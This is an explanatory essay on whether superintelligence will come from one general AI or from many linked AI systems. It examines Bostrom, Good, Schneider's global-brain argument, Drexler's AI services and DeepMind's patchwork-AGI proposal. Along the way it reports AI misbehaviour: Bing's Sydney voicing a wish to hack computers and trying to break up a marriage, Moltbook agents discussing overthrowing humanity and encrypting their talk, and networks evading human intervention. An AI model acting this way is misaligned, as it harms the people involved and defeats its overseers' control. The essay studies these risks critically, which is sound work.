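# Will superintelligence come from one general AI or from many linked systems?

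## The usual picture of AGI and the objection to it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a computer system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. There is no single accepted definition, but a common one, from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), is AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". In most warnings about advanced AI, somebody builds such a system, it becomes much cleverer than its builders, and everything then depends on whether they can still control it. Several philosophers and computer scientists think this story misdirects attention, which should go to what happens when many AI systems join together.

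### From the chess engine to superintelligence

The usual picture has three stages, and the lowest is narrow AI, which works in only one domain. The standard example is a chess engine. In the late 1950s, several experts expected that a machine able to play good chess would have reached the core of human thought. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, explains that they were wrong because a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor turned out to be enough, and an engine of that sort can do nothing but play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that a self-driving car cannot make a legal move when a chessboard is held in front of its camera, and that the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall. A narrow system can still outperform people in its own domain, as the chess computer Deep Blue did when it beat the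 world champion in 1997. Deep Blue ranks below a person on this scale only because it has one skill and a person has thousands.

Definitions of AGI differ. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind work, set the threshold at the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. They add that current models already outperform people in many respects, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, uses a much narrower definition, in which "strict AGI" is AI whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. A machine that could do everything a person can do, and could also write a ten-page paper in seconds, would meet DeepMind's definition but not Schneider's.

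Superintelligence is the highest level. Bostrom, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go, meets neither definition because it plays only Go.

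The step from AGI to superintelligence rests on an argument by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Even so, Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early.

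Good's definition requires a machine to surpass humans at every intellectual activity, but his argument depends only on its skill at designing machines. A system that was very bad at conversation could set off the same intelligence explosion if it were good enough at AI research. So the argument as it stands does not require an AGI, although most people who repeat it assume one at the start.

Bostrom compared the path to superintelligence to a railway line on which human-level AI is a minor stop that the train is likely to "swoosh right by". The experts in the surveys he reported thought a quick transition less likely than he did. Their combined estimates were a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. Human-level machine intelligence here meant a machine that can do most human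 jobs at least as well as a typical person.

### What the picture takes for granted

Good wrote about "the first ultraintelligent machine", and people still usually picture superintelligence as a single machine. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject this picture in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describing it as a "single, titanic mind" that bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence. The definition of superintelligence doesn't require a single mind. Bostrom used the word "intellect", and in the same book he described a collective superintelligence made up of many smaller intellects that together outdo humanity, and that improve when someone adds members or organises them better.

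In the usual picture, the machine also has an owner. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of Bostrom's book, describes his proposals as things developers might do to protect humanity, which they must do before they turn the machine on. This advice is for people who control a particular machine. It is much less clear who should follow it if the machine is a network that belongs to forty companies.

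The usual picture also includes a single moment when AGI arrives. In its best-known image, from a 1983 essay, the writer Vernor Vinge compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts that people who run AI companies still talk this way. Elon Musk declared in February 2025 that humanity was on the event horizon, the point of no return around a black hole. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June of that year that it was already past. A threshold is not a very useful marker if people can't agree on whether they have crossed it. Genewein and colleagues doubt that human-level AI will bring one great step change, and think a series of step changes may be a better image. Their definition of AGI also suggests that its arrival could be easy to miss, because a system that is superhuman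 at many tasks before it is average at most tasks becomes an AGI when its weaker skills catch up.

Last, the picture suggests that people may get only one chance. According to Reason's account of Bostrom, a superintelligence will resist attempts to change its final goals once it is running, so its makers have to give it the right ones beforehand. The Oxford Martin School (2014) made the same point more hopefully when it announced Bostrom's book, saying that humanity gets to make the first move. Schneider agrees that people may have a single chance to control a superintelligence and that failure could be catastrophic, but she disagrees about how superintelligence would arise. The idea of a single chance depends on the picture's other assumptions, though, because it requires a machine that someone can inspect and a period when inspecting it is still safe.

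### Models, copies and agents

To judge the alternative, a reader needs a few working terms.

A model is the trained core of an AI system, consisting of a very large set of numbers and rules for turning an input into an output. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models. Engineers feed huge quantities of text into such a model, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the numbers to bring the model's output closer to the text. Many large language models now also handle images and speech.

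An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code. The model writes its next action, and the program performs it and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the agent completes the task or stops without finishing it.

Since a model is only data and code, whoever holds the files can run many copies at once, each with the same abilities. Genewein and colleagues stress how little this resembles anything in biology, because the owner can copy an agent's memory along with its program, so that a thousand new copies start with all the experience of the original. The owner can also pause, stop and restart them.

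A thousand copies of one model, or a team of different models, need an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. Evans and colleagues point out that an agent facing a complex task can now do this itself by starting new copies, giving each a subtask and recombining the results. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) compares such a hierarchy to a research laboratory with a manager, and warns that a cautious manager agent may reject a wild hypothesis before any other agent has had time to develop it.

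Agents from different companies need a common format before they can work together. An agent communication protocol provides one through shared rules for how an agent learns what another can do, hands it a task and gets back an answer. The web relies on a similar agreement, which is why any browser can open a page from any server. A protocol depends on the role an agent fills, not on which agent fills it. Evans and colleagues compare this to a court, which works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined positions whoever fills them. Nobody has to design the whole network, so agents can trade tasks even if the firms that own them have never spoken.

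All this makes it hard to say whether a million copies of one model, working on a million different jobs, are one AI or a million. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies, and they set their bar so high partly to avoid having to decide what counts as one system. The dispute over AGI, though, depends on whether the model was already an AGI before anyone copied it, not on the number of copies. If it was, general ability arose in one system and the network came afterwards. That would fit what may be called the direct view, that a single general system can arise without anyone first assembling it from separate ones. The rival linked-systems view is that general or superhuman ability will first appear in a network of systems.

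### The objection

Schneider, who directs the Center for the Future Mind at Florida Atlantic University, put the objection most bluntly in an interview with Eric Markowitz for the online magazine Big Think. She said that the fixation on AGI is misplaced and that today's systems are savants, "brilliant at some things, and shockingly deficient at others". She argued that superintelligence "will emerge from savant-like systems linking together into megasystems", not suddenly from AGI, and that this is where the danger lies. She uses "megasystem" to mean a network of AI services that behaves as a system in its own right.

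Evans and colleagues also object to the single-mind picture, which they call "almost certainly wrong". They fear that it leads governments to write policies against a technology that may never exist. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues argue that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own.

Schneider is describing links between systems that are already general, not between narrow ones such as a chess engine and a route planner. She calls chatbots "clearly domain general" because they combine material from many subjects and from text, sound and images. In her view they are general intelligences, though not strict AGIs. A savant system has some superhuman abilities and some marked deficits, and it can have both across a very wide range of subjects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny any sharp break between narrow and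 general intelligence. They argue that every intelligence, including human intelligence, is narrow in some ways, and they would drop the three-stage scale. Bostrom's 2014 statement that essentially all the AI systems in use were narrow was fair then but would not be now. Whether that means the middle stage has begun depends on whose definition of AGI is used.

Schneider's few sentences to Markowitz contain four separate claims:

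- Present AI systems are uneven, far above people at some things and well below them at others.
- A human-like AGI is not a stage that AI has to pass through on the way to superintelligence.
- Superintelligence will come from systems linking together.
- The main danger lies in the linked systems and not in any single one.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence. Machines' abilities are uneven now, but we can infer little from that about future machines. Developers might train the weak spots out of a single model, which would then be one general machine.

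Whether AI can skip AGI depends largely on the definition. It cannot skip AGI in DeepMind's sense, because anything that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain is also at least as capable as they are at most tasks. But it can skip strict AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to a climber who must pass the three-quarter mark on the way to a summit but need not take the same path as other hikers, though they doubt that this mountain has a well-defined summit. Even if AI skips strict AGI, superintelligence need not come from a network. Schneider allows that a savant system could become superintelligent without ever matching the human profile, a route that her prediction in the interview rules out.

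Linking could also matter, but later than she expects. Genewein and colleagues name four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new kinds of algorithms, groups of agents, and AI that improves AI. They think several may operate at once. In the third route, the agents are already AGIs when they form a group, so AGI would still come first even if linking them led to superintelligence.

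Linked systems can do harm without any superintelligence. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs began to pass the same contracts rapidly among themselves. One large selling program was set to treat heavy trading as a sign of a healthy market, so it sold faster. At its worst, the crash had wiped a trillion dollars off the market, before an automatic halt in trading stopped the spiral. Bostrom, who describes the crash, notes that the programs were not particularly intelligent, and he regards the threat as fundamentally different from the one that concerns him. Conversely, a single system with one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, might do the worst of the damage years before a network became the first superintelligence.

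## Schneider's argument: savant systems that join into megasystems

The position that Schneider summarised for Markowitz comes from a much longer argument about the internet. She presented it in two lectures in Lisbon in June 2024, and the philosophy journal *Disputatio* published the written version online in January 2026, in an issue dated November 2024. Her main conclusion is that people who connect closely enough to the internet's AI systems become part of a "global brain". Her claims about AGI and linked systems are steps toward that conclusion, and she supports some much better than others.

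### Strict AGI and why a chatbot would miss it

Schneider starts from what she calls the Standard View, the familiar story in which an AGI redesigns itself until it becomes superintelligent. She thinks writers who tell this story usually have strict AGI in mind, meaning a machine whose behaviour matches a normal human's, though it need not run the same algorithms as a brain. She contrasts this with a looser kind of general intelligence, which dogs and octopuses also have because they combine information from different senses and respond flexibly to new situations.

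Chatbots have general intelligence in the looser sense, but they miss the strict standard in two ways. One is that they have weaknesses that normal adults mostly lack, such as making up answers. They also flatter users, because companies train them on users' ratings and users tend to prefer answers that match what they already think. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, said it wanted to hack into computers and tried to break up a reporter's marriage. People have different characteristic limits, such as a working memory that holds only about three to seven items.

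Chatbots also have abilities that people lack. No person can call up ten quotations defining AGI in milliseconds, or draw on much of the internet to answer a question. Even if engineers fixed all of a chatbot's weaknesses, these extra abilities would keep it from being a strict AGI. It would have to be "dumbed down" to qualify, and Schneider can't see why any designer would remove a valuable skill just to satisfy a definition. So AI could go from chatbots to something far more capable than people without ever resembling a person.

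This argument works, but it is easy to make because strict AGI is defined so narrowly. Read literally, the definition excludes any machine with even one superhuman skill, including fast arithmetic. Defenders of the Standard View probably did not all have strict AGI in mind. One of the works Schneider cites for the usual meaning is a book co-edited by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who later wrote, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, that AGI is "not intrinsically tied to any particular characteristics of human beings". Other people set a much lower bar for AGI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an argument that current language models already have general intelligence, and that the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence we require before attributing it to individual people. Someone who accepts that argument will say that AGI has come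 before superintelligence after all, and Schneider could agree without conceding anything.

Schneider warns that people who expect a humanlike machine to arrive first, as a sign that superintelligence is near, may overlook a very capable system because it still makes silly mistakes. This warning holds regardless of who used which definition.

She calls chatbots savant systems because of this mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel endorse this part of her argument but have reservations about the word "savant". It comes from savant syndrome, in which a person with a cognitive or developmental disability has some extraordinary skill, such as naming the weekday of any date. Much of the autistic community finds the concept deeply problematic, partly because of the old stereotype of the "idiot savant".

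Schneider then groups savant systems and superintelligences together as "hyperintelligences". The category includes ordinary chatbots from 2023, although its name suggests something beyond superintelligence. She likes it because it doesn't treat the human mind as a milestone. The drawback is that a statement about hyperintelligence can be true of ChatGPT but irrelevant to superintelligence.

Schneider writes that a savant system could become superintelligent. In her paper, a superintelligence outsmarts people in every way, while a savant system still has weaknesses, so she must mean that it could lose those weaknesses and keep its extra abilities. She mentions one possibility, a hybrid of a language model and symbolic AI, the older kind of program that works by explicit rules. She also allows that AI may never surpass people at everything, and gives reasoning about consciousness, emotions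 and morality as possible exceptions.

### The Global Brain Argument

The argument itself has four premises:

1. The hyperintelligence premise: AI keeps getting smarter until there are one or more hyperintelligent AIs.
2. The global brain premise: at least one of these AIs is a global brain, with an integrated worldwide presence on the internet, and it includes leading apps and search engines or cooperates with them.
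3. The nodes premise: people become "dynamical nodes" in a global brain.
4. If all of this is true, the people who are "wired in" are part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that these people are part of a global brain.

A node is anything that supplies the system with information or does some of its computing. A camera that films a beach only sends information, so it is a one-way node. A dynamical node also receives information and responds to it. Schneider discusses brain implants and smart clothing, but she thinks a phone is enough to make a person a dynamical node. When someone scrolls through a social media feed, the platform collects data on what holds their attention, its algorithm uses the data to choose the next post, and the post affects what the person does next. This does not make the phone part of the person's mind. Schneider doubts that a laptop could be part of someone's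 mind, but she thinks a well-integrated brain implant could be.

Once a chatbot counts as hyperintelligent, the hyperintelligence premise is already true. Schneider thinks the nodes premise is also true, but her evidence shows only that people are already nodes in particular networks of AI services, such as a social media platform. If no global brain exists yet, nobody can be a node in one. Whether any of those networks belongs to a global brain depends on the global brain premise, which she is unsure of.

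The hyperintelligence premise offers little evidence for a global brain. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are enough to make the premise true, but a global brain would be a far larger system that happens to fall under the same broad term.

### What would count as a global brain

Schneider's working definition of a global brain has five conditions. The system draws on a large amount of internet content. It has many of the human brain's capacities, such as attention, memory and face recognition. Its nodes include data centres, sensors and human users. It is a complex adaptive system. Either an organisation controls it, or it can make decisions and pursue goals by itself.

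A complex adaptive system is a set of connected parts that adapt together, such as an economy or a flock of birds. The parts learn from experience, and the whole responds to disturbances from outside and inside. Control is at least partly spread out, although a lot of information may pass through hubs. The parts can organise themselves without a director, and the behaviour of the whole is emergent.

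Schneider uses "emergence" to mean weak emergence, a concept she takes from the philosopher David Chalmers. A pattern is weakly emergent if it arises from the parts of a system but is unexpected given the principles that govern those parts. For example, someone who knew exactly how each bird reacts to its neighbours might still not foresee the shapes a flock makes. If a pattern is strongly emergent, nobody could deduce it from the parts even in principle. Schneider needs only the weak kind, which is common in economies and ecosystems and involves nothing mysterious. The term implies only that a pattern is unexpected, so it can apply to a stock market crash as well as to a discovery.

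Schneider calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organisation controls it, and autonomous if it sets its own goals and acts on them. The owners of an autonomous global brain may be unable to predict or understand its actions, which could include attacking a network or getting round human attempts to intervene. A global brain doesn't need beliefs, desires or free will to be autonomous. The same system can be both leashed in and autonomous, because a company might control most of it while some parts act by themselves.

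Neither kind of global brain is safe. A leashed-in one would give a government an excellent tool for watching its citizens or spreading false information during a war. Schneider expects an authoritarian state to control the system tightly, but she thinks it could become autonomous anyway. She doesn't think a global brain is bad in itself, and suggests that one might warn people of natural disasters or help with climate research.

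She argues that a global brain could form mostly for commercial reasons. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns a search engine that by her figure handles about 92% of searches, and it also owns Gmail, Maps, Translate and many other services. These services share databases and language models and adapt to one another's information. They are also hard to avoid, since someone whose colleagues all edit in Google Docs will have to use it too. Companies profit from closer integration, and governments have similar reasons to connect their cameras, sensors and records.

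Some of the services in the network she imagines are narrow, such as a map service that does little except maps. But she thinks connecting them takes increasingly general AI, which can sort through many kinds of data and pass results from one service to another.

### Does one exist already?

Schneider says she can't tell whether the global brain premise is true yet, but she believes it either is now or will be within five to ten years, barring unforeseen circumstances. She finished the paper in January 2025, so the latest date in her forecast is 2035.

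She is uncertain for several reasons. Companies show the public what their products can do, but governments may run secret networks, which she calls "shadow megasystems", that draw on the public ones. Nobody outside knows how capable these are or how closely they connect. There is also no theory of how such a network evolves, since markets, computing costs and regulations shape it instead of natural selection. A person inside the network might understand it no better than an ant understands its colony.

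Schneider admits that readers may be frustrated that she won't firmly say her own argument is true. Her caution is reasonable, but it makes the forecast very hard to test. If a global brain can exist without anyone noticing, failure to find one is weak evidence against it. She also doesn't say how much integration is enough for a system to count as one. She mentions that mathematical measures of complexity could help but doesn't apply any, so two people looking at the same internet in 2035 could disagree about whether she had been right.

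### Earlier global brains

The idea is much older than chatbots. In *World Brain* (1938), the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a constantly updated store of all human knowledge, open to everyone and copied in many places so that no disaster could destroy it. He hoped it would lead to a more peaceful world.

By the time Francis Heylighen reviewed the history in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011), the internet had made a version of this idea look much less fanciful. He observed that the network was becoming more global, more tightly linked to its users and more intelligent in how it supported them. He sorted the earlier thinkers into three groups. Some saw society or the whole planet as a living thing, others wanted a universal network of knowledge, as Wells did, and the rest expected something above the level of the individual to evolve. According to web3.lu (2013), a personal website, Heylighen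 and Goertzel founded a discussion forum for researchers on the subject in 1996. Goertzel was especially enthusiastic and described the internet as the larval form of a new kind of intelligent organism.

Schneider doesn't expect the whole internet to become one mind, and she doesn't assume that a global brain would be conscious. She also thinks the older writers were too hopeful because they didn't foresee badly aligned AI, cyberattacks or what social media would do to public debate.

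The main change is what the network consists of. Wells imagined people sharing documents, and the French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined a planetary brain whose neurons are human brains. Undark's *Book Review* of Robert Wright's *The God Test* describes an updated version in which more and more of the neurons are AIs. Schneider had moved in this direction by April 2023, when she and Kyle Kilian warned in the *Wall Street Journal* about large numbers of chatbots from different companies interacting online. The word "megasystem" comes from that article, as does the control problem she now considers more dangerous than a single rogue AI.

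### Control without a controller

Schneider and Kilian describe a control problem that can arise even if every system is fairly well behaved, whereas the usual control problem involves a single system that can outthink its makers. Different organisations build AI systems for different purposes, sometimes to compete with one another, and these systems then interact on the internet. Some users deliberately try to subvert them. The combined result may be something that no company intended and that no company or government has the authority to correct.

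Normal precautions for chatbots don't cover megasystems. A company can release a chatbot to a few users, see what goes wrong and change it, as Microsoft did with Sydney. Schneider compares relying on this method for megasystems to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves.

Schneider's definition of a megasystem has broadened slightly. In *Chatbot Epistemology*, Schneider (2024) described megasystems as arising from large parts of the public internet and wrote that no single company or government could control one. The *Disputatio* paper also counts the connected services of a single company, which she calls a "proprietary" megasystem. Its owner could in principle disconnect its parts, so the full control problem applies to "hybrid" megasystems, which form from the services of several organisations. Proprietary examples such as Alphabet are easy to find, but they don't show that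 hybrid megasystems exist or that nobody can control them.

Schneider's experimental evidence is slim. In a hide-and-seek game run by OpenAI, two teams of AI players learned to stockpile objects to gain an advantage over each other. This shows that competing AI systems can find tactics nobody planned. But Schneider concedes that the game was a small, enclosed world, and one laboratory ran all of it and could stop it at any time. That control would be missing on the open internet.

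A better illustration came in January 2026, when the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Nautilus' *ChatGPT Gave Out My Office Address. Then Someone Showed Up*, an interview with Schneider, describes what happened next. Some agents founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Others discussed overthrowing humanity and encrypted their conversations. It then turned out that people were impersonating some of the agents and telling others what to post. On 1 February a leak exposed users' email addresses and private messages.

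In the first published version of her Nautilus interview, Schneider said this was exactly what she and Kilian had predicted. In an edited version, she adds that Moltbook's agents were all on one platform, which is an important qualification because someone could switch Moltbook off. She called it a "tinkertoy case" and said the real difficulty would come when agents from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek interact across the internet, with different corporate interests behind them.

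Even as a toy case, Moltbook is weaker evidence than it seems. Schneider herself finds the religion unsurprising, because the agents' models learned from human writing, which is full of religions and stories about robot revolts. She attributes the data leak to the agents' interaction, but a poorly secured website can leak private messages without any agents. The megasystem control problem predicts that agents will influence one another in ways that tests of each agent alone would miss. A convincing example would have to show such influence, and nothing in the Moltbook episode clearly required it.

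### Where does the network end?

Moltbook is a much better example of what Schneider calls the network identification problem. Users, and even specialists, find it hard to tell where a network begins and ends.

An investigator looking for the source of one of the plans to overthrow humanity would first have to find out whether an agent or a person wrote it. If it was an agent, she would need to know which company's model it used, what its owner had told it to do, and which other services it could reach. She could not learn any of this from Moltbook's list of accounts. The owner who instructed the agent and the company that trained its model would both have helped produce the plan, though the site might not mention either.

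On the open internet, one app can serve several overlapping AI networks at once, and each network may use the app's data differently. Some members of a network may also be hidden. A common complaint is that AI models are "black boxes" whose inner workings nobody can follow. With these networks, people may not even know which systems to examine, as they would with a single model.

The identification problem makes the control problem worse, because nobody can test a network or shut it down without knowing what belongs to it. It is also a problem for Schneider's theory, which treats a megasystem as a system in its own right. If experts can't say where a megasystem starts and stops, they will also have trouble showing that it is one system rather than many separate programs that exchange data.

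Schneider told Markowitz that people are far more likely to lose control of a megasystem than of a single AI. Her paper explains how people could lose control of a megasystem, but it doesn't compare the likelihood of the two outcomes. The most frightening incident she described to Nautilus involved a single product. ChatGPT gave out her office location and repeatedly encouraged some users to contact her, and one of them turned up.

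### From connected to superintelligent

Even if Schneider is right that AI services will join into huge networks that surprise everybody and that nobody controls, it doesn't follow that any of these networks will be superintelligent. Road traffic, for example, is a huge network that nobody fully controls, but it isn't intelligent.

Schneider doesn't really try to close this gap in her paper. She writes that a global brain would exceed people in many respects, but a chatbot already does. She also gave Markowitz no separate argument for her prediction that superintelligence will come from linking systems.

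The most natural way to fill the gap is to say that savant systems could cover for each other's weaknesses. Suppose two chatbots each get one question in ten wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only one question in a hundred, so the pair could do much better than either alone, provided there is some way to tell which answer is right when they disagree. If they always fail on the same questions, the pair will still get one in ten wrong.

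Schneider's description of chatbots suggests that their mistakes would often coincide. She thinks that certain weaknesses are characteristic of large language models in general, and that making things up may be part of their nature. She also counts shared language models and databases as signs of an integrated network, and parts that share a model will tend to share its errors. Her hybrid of a language model and symbolic AI looks more promising, since symbolic models, she says, don't make things up in this way. But a company could build that hybrid as one product, without a global network.

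She does offer one general reason why connection might help. When cells join to form an animal, each loses some freedom to act on its own, and the animal processes information more efficiently as a result. Schneider calls this loss "dissolvence" and suggests that a global brain could become more efficient in a similar way. But natural selection eliminated the animals whose cells cooperated badly, and by her own account no such process shapes the internet. Market forces shape it instead, and they may reward a network for holding people's attention whether or not it makes any person or system more intelligent. One of the closest feedback loops in her paper is between a social media feed and its user, and she thinks it makes the user reason worse.

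Schneider told Nautilus that interaction can make a group stronger or weaker, and gave the example of colleagues who are pleasant individually but dysfunctional together. That seems right, so her prediction needs evidence, such as experiments on teams of agents, about which outcome to expect from AI systems.

In the same interview, she said that she and Kilian had suggested AGI itself "could be a collective". She can't have meant strict AGI, since a worldwide network would hardly behave like a normal human. If AGI can be a collective, it is one of the things that linking might produce, and no longer the distraction she described to Markowitz. That brings her view close to the patchwork AGI of Tomašev and colleagues.

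In the main published response to the paper so far, Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend Schneider's criticism of AGI as a milestone but don't assess the four premises. They mention the global brain only as the setting in which she made that criticism. Someone defending the prediction about linking would have to explain how the connected systems divide up a task, and why they should do better together than the best of them could alone.

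## Drexler and DeepMind researchers: general ability from a division of labour

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large enough collection of specialised AI systems would amount to general intelligence. He thought advanced AI would work much like a firm that designs and sells aeroplanes. Nobody in the firm can do every job, but it gives each job to someone who can and passes the results along. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proposed a similar route to AGI through teams of agents. Both arguments start from how engineers build software and what it costs to run, so neither depends on the idea of a global brain.

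### AI as a collection of services

Drexler wrote the report between 2016 and 2018 as a series of documents for people who worried about AI safety. He suggested looking at what AI systems do for their users, whereas many of these readers pictured advanced AI as a mind with its own goals. Programs that translate text or recognise faces, for example, provide services. The user may be another program, as when the route-planning software in a self-driving car relies on software that interprets the camera images.

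Most services are bounded, meaning that the job has a limited scope and an end. Translating well, for example, takes enormous knowledge, and a translator of textbooks and novels would benefit from knowing chemistry, history and psychology. But the job is still only to turn one text into another, and a program can do it without long-term plans. Drexler wrote that the components of an efficient AI development system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", because he thought that pressure to make such programs faster would strip out any computing that didn't serve the task.

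No fixed list of services could cover everything people might want. We call a person intelligent partly because she can learn a job she has never done before. Drexler's equivalent is a service that develops new services. It finds out what the client wants, proposes a design, builds and tests it, and improves it once people are using it. Unlike a person, who changes by learning, software can build a new program without changing itself. Drexler calls this arrangement "comprehensive AI services" and says that "comprehensive" means the same as "general" in AGI.

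On this account, the collection has general intelligence even if none of its members does. This version of the linked-systems view differs from Schneider's because engineers and customers connect the services on purpose. But Drexler warned that connected services might start to behave like an agent with goals nobody intended, and he wanted more research on when this would happen.

### Automated research without a single agent

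Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that can design better machines. Drexler agrees that AI could speed up AI research with no obvious limit, but he denies that one machine has to do the work.

AI research consists of many tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing tests, searching for better model designs and designing chips. No researcher has to be good at all of them. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate each of these, and each task it takes over speeds up the rest, including further automation. When Drexler wrote, researchers were already using automatic search to find better designs for neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. He expected people's share of the work to shrink until they mainly described what they wanted and judged the results. AI would produce better AI without any individual system needing to rewrite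 itself.

Drexler also doubts that anyone would have a good reason to build the self-improving agent in Good's story. Before such an agent could take over the world, it would have to be very good at building AI, since that is how it is supposed to become good at everything else. Its developers could first use this skill in their ordinary research, where they can inspect and test each part. The technology needed for a dangerous AGI would therefore first produce a very capable set of services. Combining these services in one autonomous agent would take extra work and, in his view, add nothing that customers or armies need. His opponents reply that people will pay for an agent that can run a whole project.

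Drexler expects somebody to build an AGI unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to, and he admits that powerful services would make building one easier. But he predicts that services with superhuman abilities will come first, so people will already have strong tools for dealing with an AGI when one appears.

Drexler's argument about research shows that an intelligence explosion doesn't require an agent that modifies itself. But it doesn't show that the systems doing the research will be specialists, because copies of one general model could write the tests, search for new designs and plan the chips.

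### Reasons to specialise

Drexler argued separately that AI systems will be specialists, starting with the example of human organisations. A chemical company needs people who understand organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, finance and customer relations, but its accountant doesn't need to know chemistry. Because these fields have little to do with one another, different people can learn them at the same time. Drexler expected the same to be true of machines.

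He also doubted that developers could train one system to do everything. They can train a system "end to end", adjusting all of it to improve the final result without specifying the steps in between, but he couldn't see how this would teach the same system both skilful driving and witty conversation. A system trained only on driving would also have gaps. Children rarely chase balls into traffic, so its training data would contain few examples. A service trained on how children behave in playgrounds could help the car predict what they will do.

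Large language models have made much of this argument outdated. A single model trained on text can converse, translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and the same text covers playgrounds as well as roads. It is much easier now to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the whole of human knowledge than it was when Drexler wrote that this was difficult.

One of Drexler's most interesting pieces of evidence also fits a single system. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues built a translation program containing thousands of small networks and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. Nobody assigned the networks roles, but during training they came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning. Drexler reasonably concludes that dividing the labour helps even with a task that looks indivisible. But these networks were all parts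 of one model. A single general product may also divide labour internally, so the benefits of specialisation are no reason to expect a network of separate products.

Drexler believes that AI has developed as he expected. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that systems with several components have become dominant and that orchestration is now central. He describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". His account fits how many companies use AI, but the components they connect are often general models. The trend supports his view that people will build AI systems out of parts, but it doesn't show whether general ability comes from putting the parts together.

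### How a request finds the right service

Millions of services would be useless if nobody could find the right one. Drexler suggests a method that online shops already use to recommend products. A trained network turns each request into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and does the same for each service. Training arranges the vectors so that a request lies close to the services that suit it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

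cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (|q| |s|)

Here q is the vector for the request and s is the vector for a service. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. For a request at (3, 4), a service at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which is a close match, while a service at (4, −3) scores 0. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers. At that size, two random vectors nearly always score close to 0, so a clearly higher score is unlikely to be chance.

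To show that the search can be fast, Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 close matches among more than ten million entries within milliseconds. The Chinese company Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. Drexler pictures services as tiles covering a floor of possible tasks, with larger tiles for broader services. A request that falls into a gap between tiles goes to a slower service that uses more resources and builds whatever is missing.

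This works best when the client can describe a task clearly. If a client asks whether to buy shares in a company, a system has to break that decision into tasks before it can look for services.

### A patchwork of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, published in December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind credit Drexler with the general idea of a division of labour and apply it to agents that run on language models. They define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task people routinely perform. This is stricter than the definition in DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, which requires a system to perform only most cognitive tasks. In a patchwork AGI, only the group of agents as a whole would meet the stricter definition.

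Such a group needs members with complementary skills. Agents differ in their tools (one may have access to a database, another may be able to run code) and in their scaffolding, the surrounding program that guides a model through a task. Scaffolding for insurance claims might contain the industry's rules and force the model to check them in a fixed order, which would make the agent better at claims but often worse at other things. An agent can send a task to whichever other agent has the right skill or tool. If none of them can do it, the group can split or reformulate the task. This lets the group get round the limits of any one model, such as the amount of text it can handle at once.

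Tomašev and colleagues compare these groups to companies, whose members work together as a unit, and to markets, where participants pursue their own interests and learn from prices what others want. They think groups of agents could coordinate better than groups of people. Agents can exchange large amounts of information quickly, and one coordinator can talk to all of them directly, without layers of managers. Agents that are copies of one model are also less likely to work against each other.

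When agents are copies of one model, they can complement one another only through differences in their tools and scaffolding, and the model may already have had any general ability they show together. The patchwork hypothesis is much more distinct from the idea of a single general AI when the agents run on models with different abilities.

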